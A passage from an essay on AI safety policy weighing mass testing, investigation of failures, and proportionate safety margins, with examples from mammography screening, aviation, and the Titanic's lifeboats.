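AI is in some ways easier to study than a bridge or a pilot, because a company can test a model millions of times without risking anyone's life. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in a million is dangerous, the clinic's supplier would need to test 3 million drafts and find no dangerous ones. Generating the drafts at two cents each would cost $60,000, but grading them at a minute each would take doctors 50,000 hours. Mass testing is therefore most useful when a computer can mark the answers, as it can for many programming tasks.

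Copying also helps investigators. They can run the same AI model on the same task thousands of times, changing one detail at a time to find out what triggered a failure, whereas the BEA could not put the same crew back into the same storm. This works only if the developer has kept that version of the model and detailed logs, which is a good reason to adopt GovAI's recommendation that rules specify what data developers must preserve.

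Developers can also correct every copy of a model at once, as Waymo does with its cars, but Morey and colleagues warn against relying on such corrections. Users still need to be able to recognise failures that the last update did not fix.

### Do heavy margins cost more than they save?

Safety margins can do harm by keeping good systems out of use. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading. A programme that screens 500,000 women a year would find about 700 cancers later if it waited another year for more evidence, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm. A cautious regulator may overlook these delayed diagnoses, because nobody investigates a cancer that an unused system would have found.

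This is a strong objection to waiting, but many safety margins don't require waiting. The screening programme could start using AI now and still have two radiologists read a random tenth of the mammograms without AI. It would keep about 90% of the benefit and could notice if the AI became less accurate. Spending caps, logs and staged releases also limit the damage from a system while people use it.

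Margins should also depend on the harm at stake. Varshney and Alemzadeh would reduce uncertainty only where a bad outcome would be serious, so a system that recommends films needs little protection. In serious cases, Hansson's argument for putting lifeboats on a supposedly unsinkable ship also applies to AI. The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its builders trusted its watertight compartments, and Hansson draws the related lesson that improving an early barrier does not justify weakening a later one. An AI company could make the same mistake by training a model to behave better and then loosening the controls on what the model can access.

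Learning from failures in use is reasonable when people can recover from them. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think it suits systems whose failure would be irreversible for society. For those systems, developers should have to make a convincing safety case before anyone depends on them, even if that delays real benefits.
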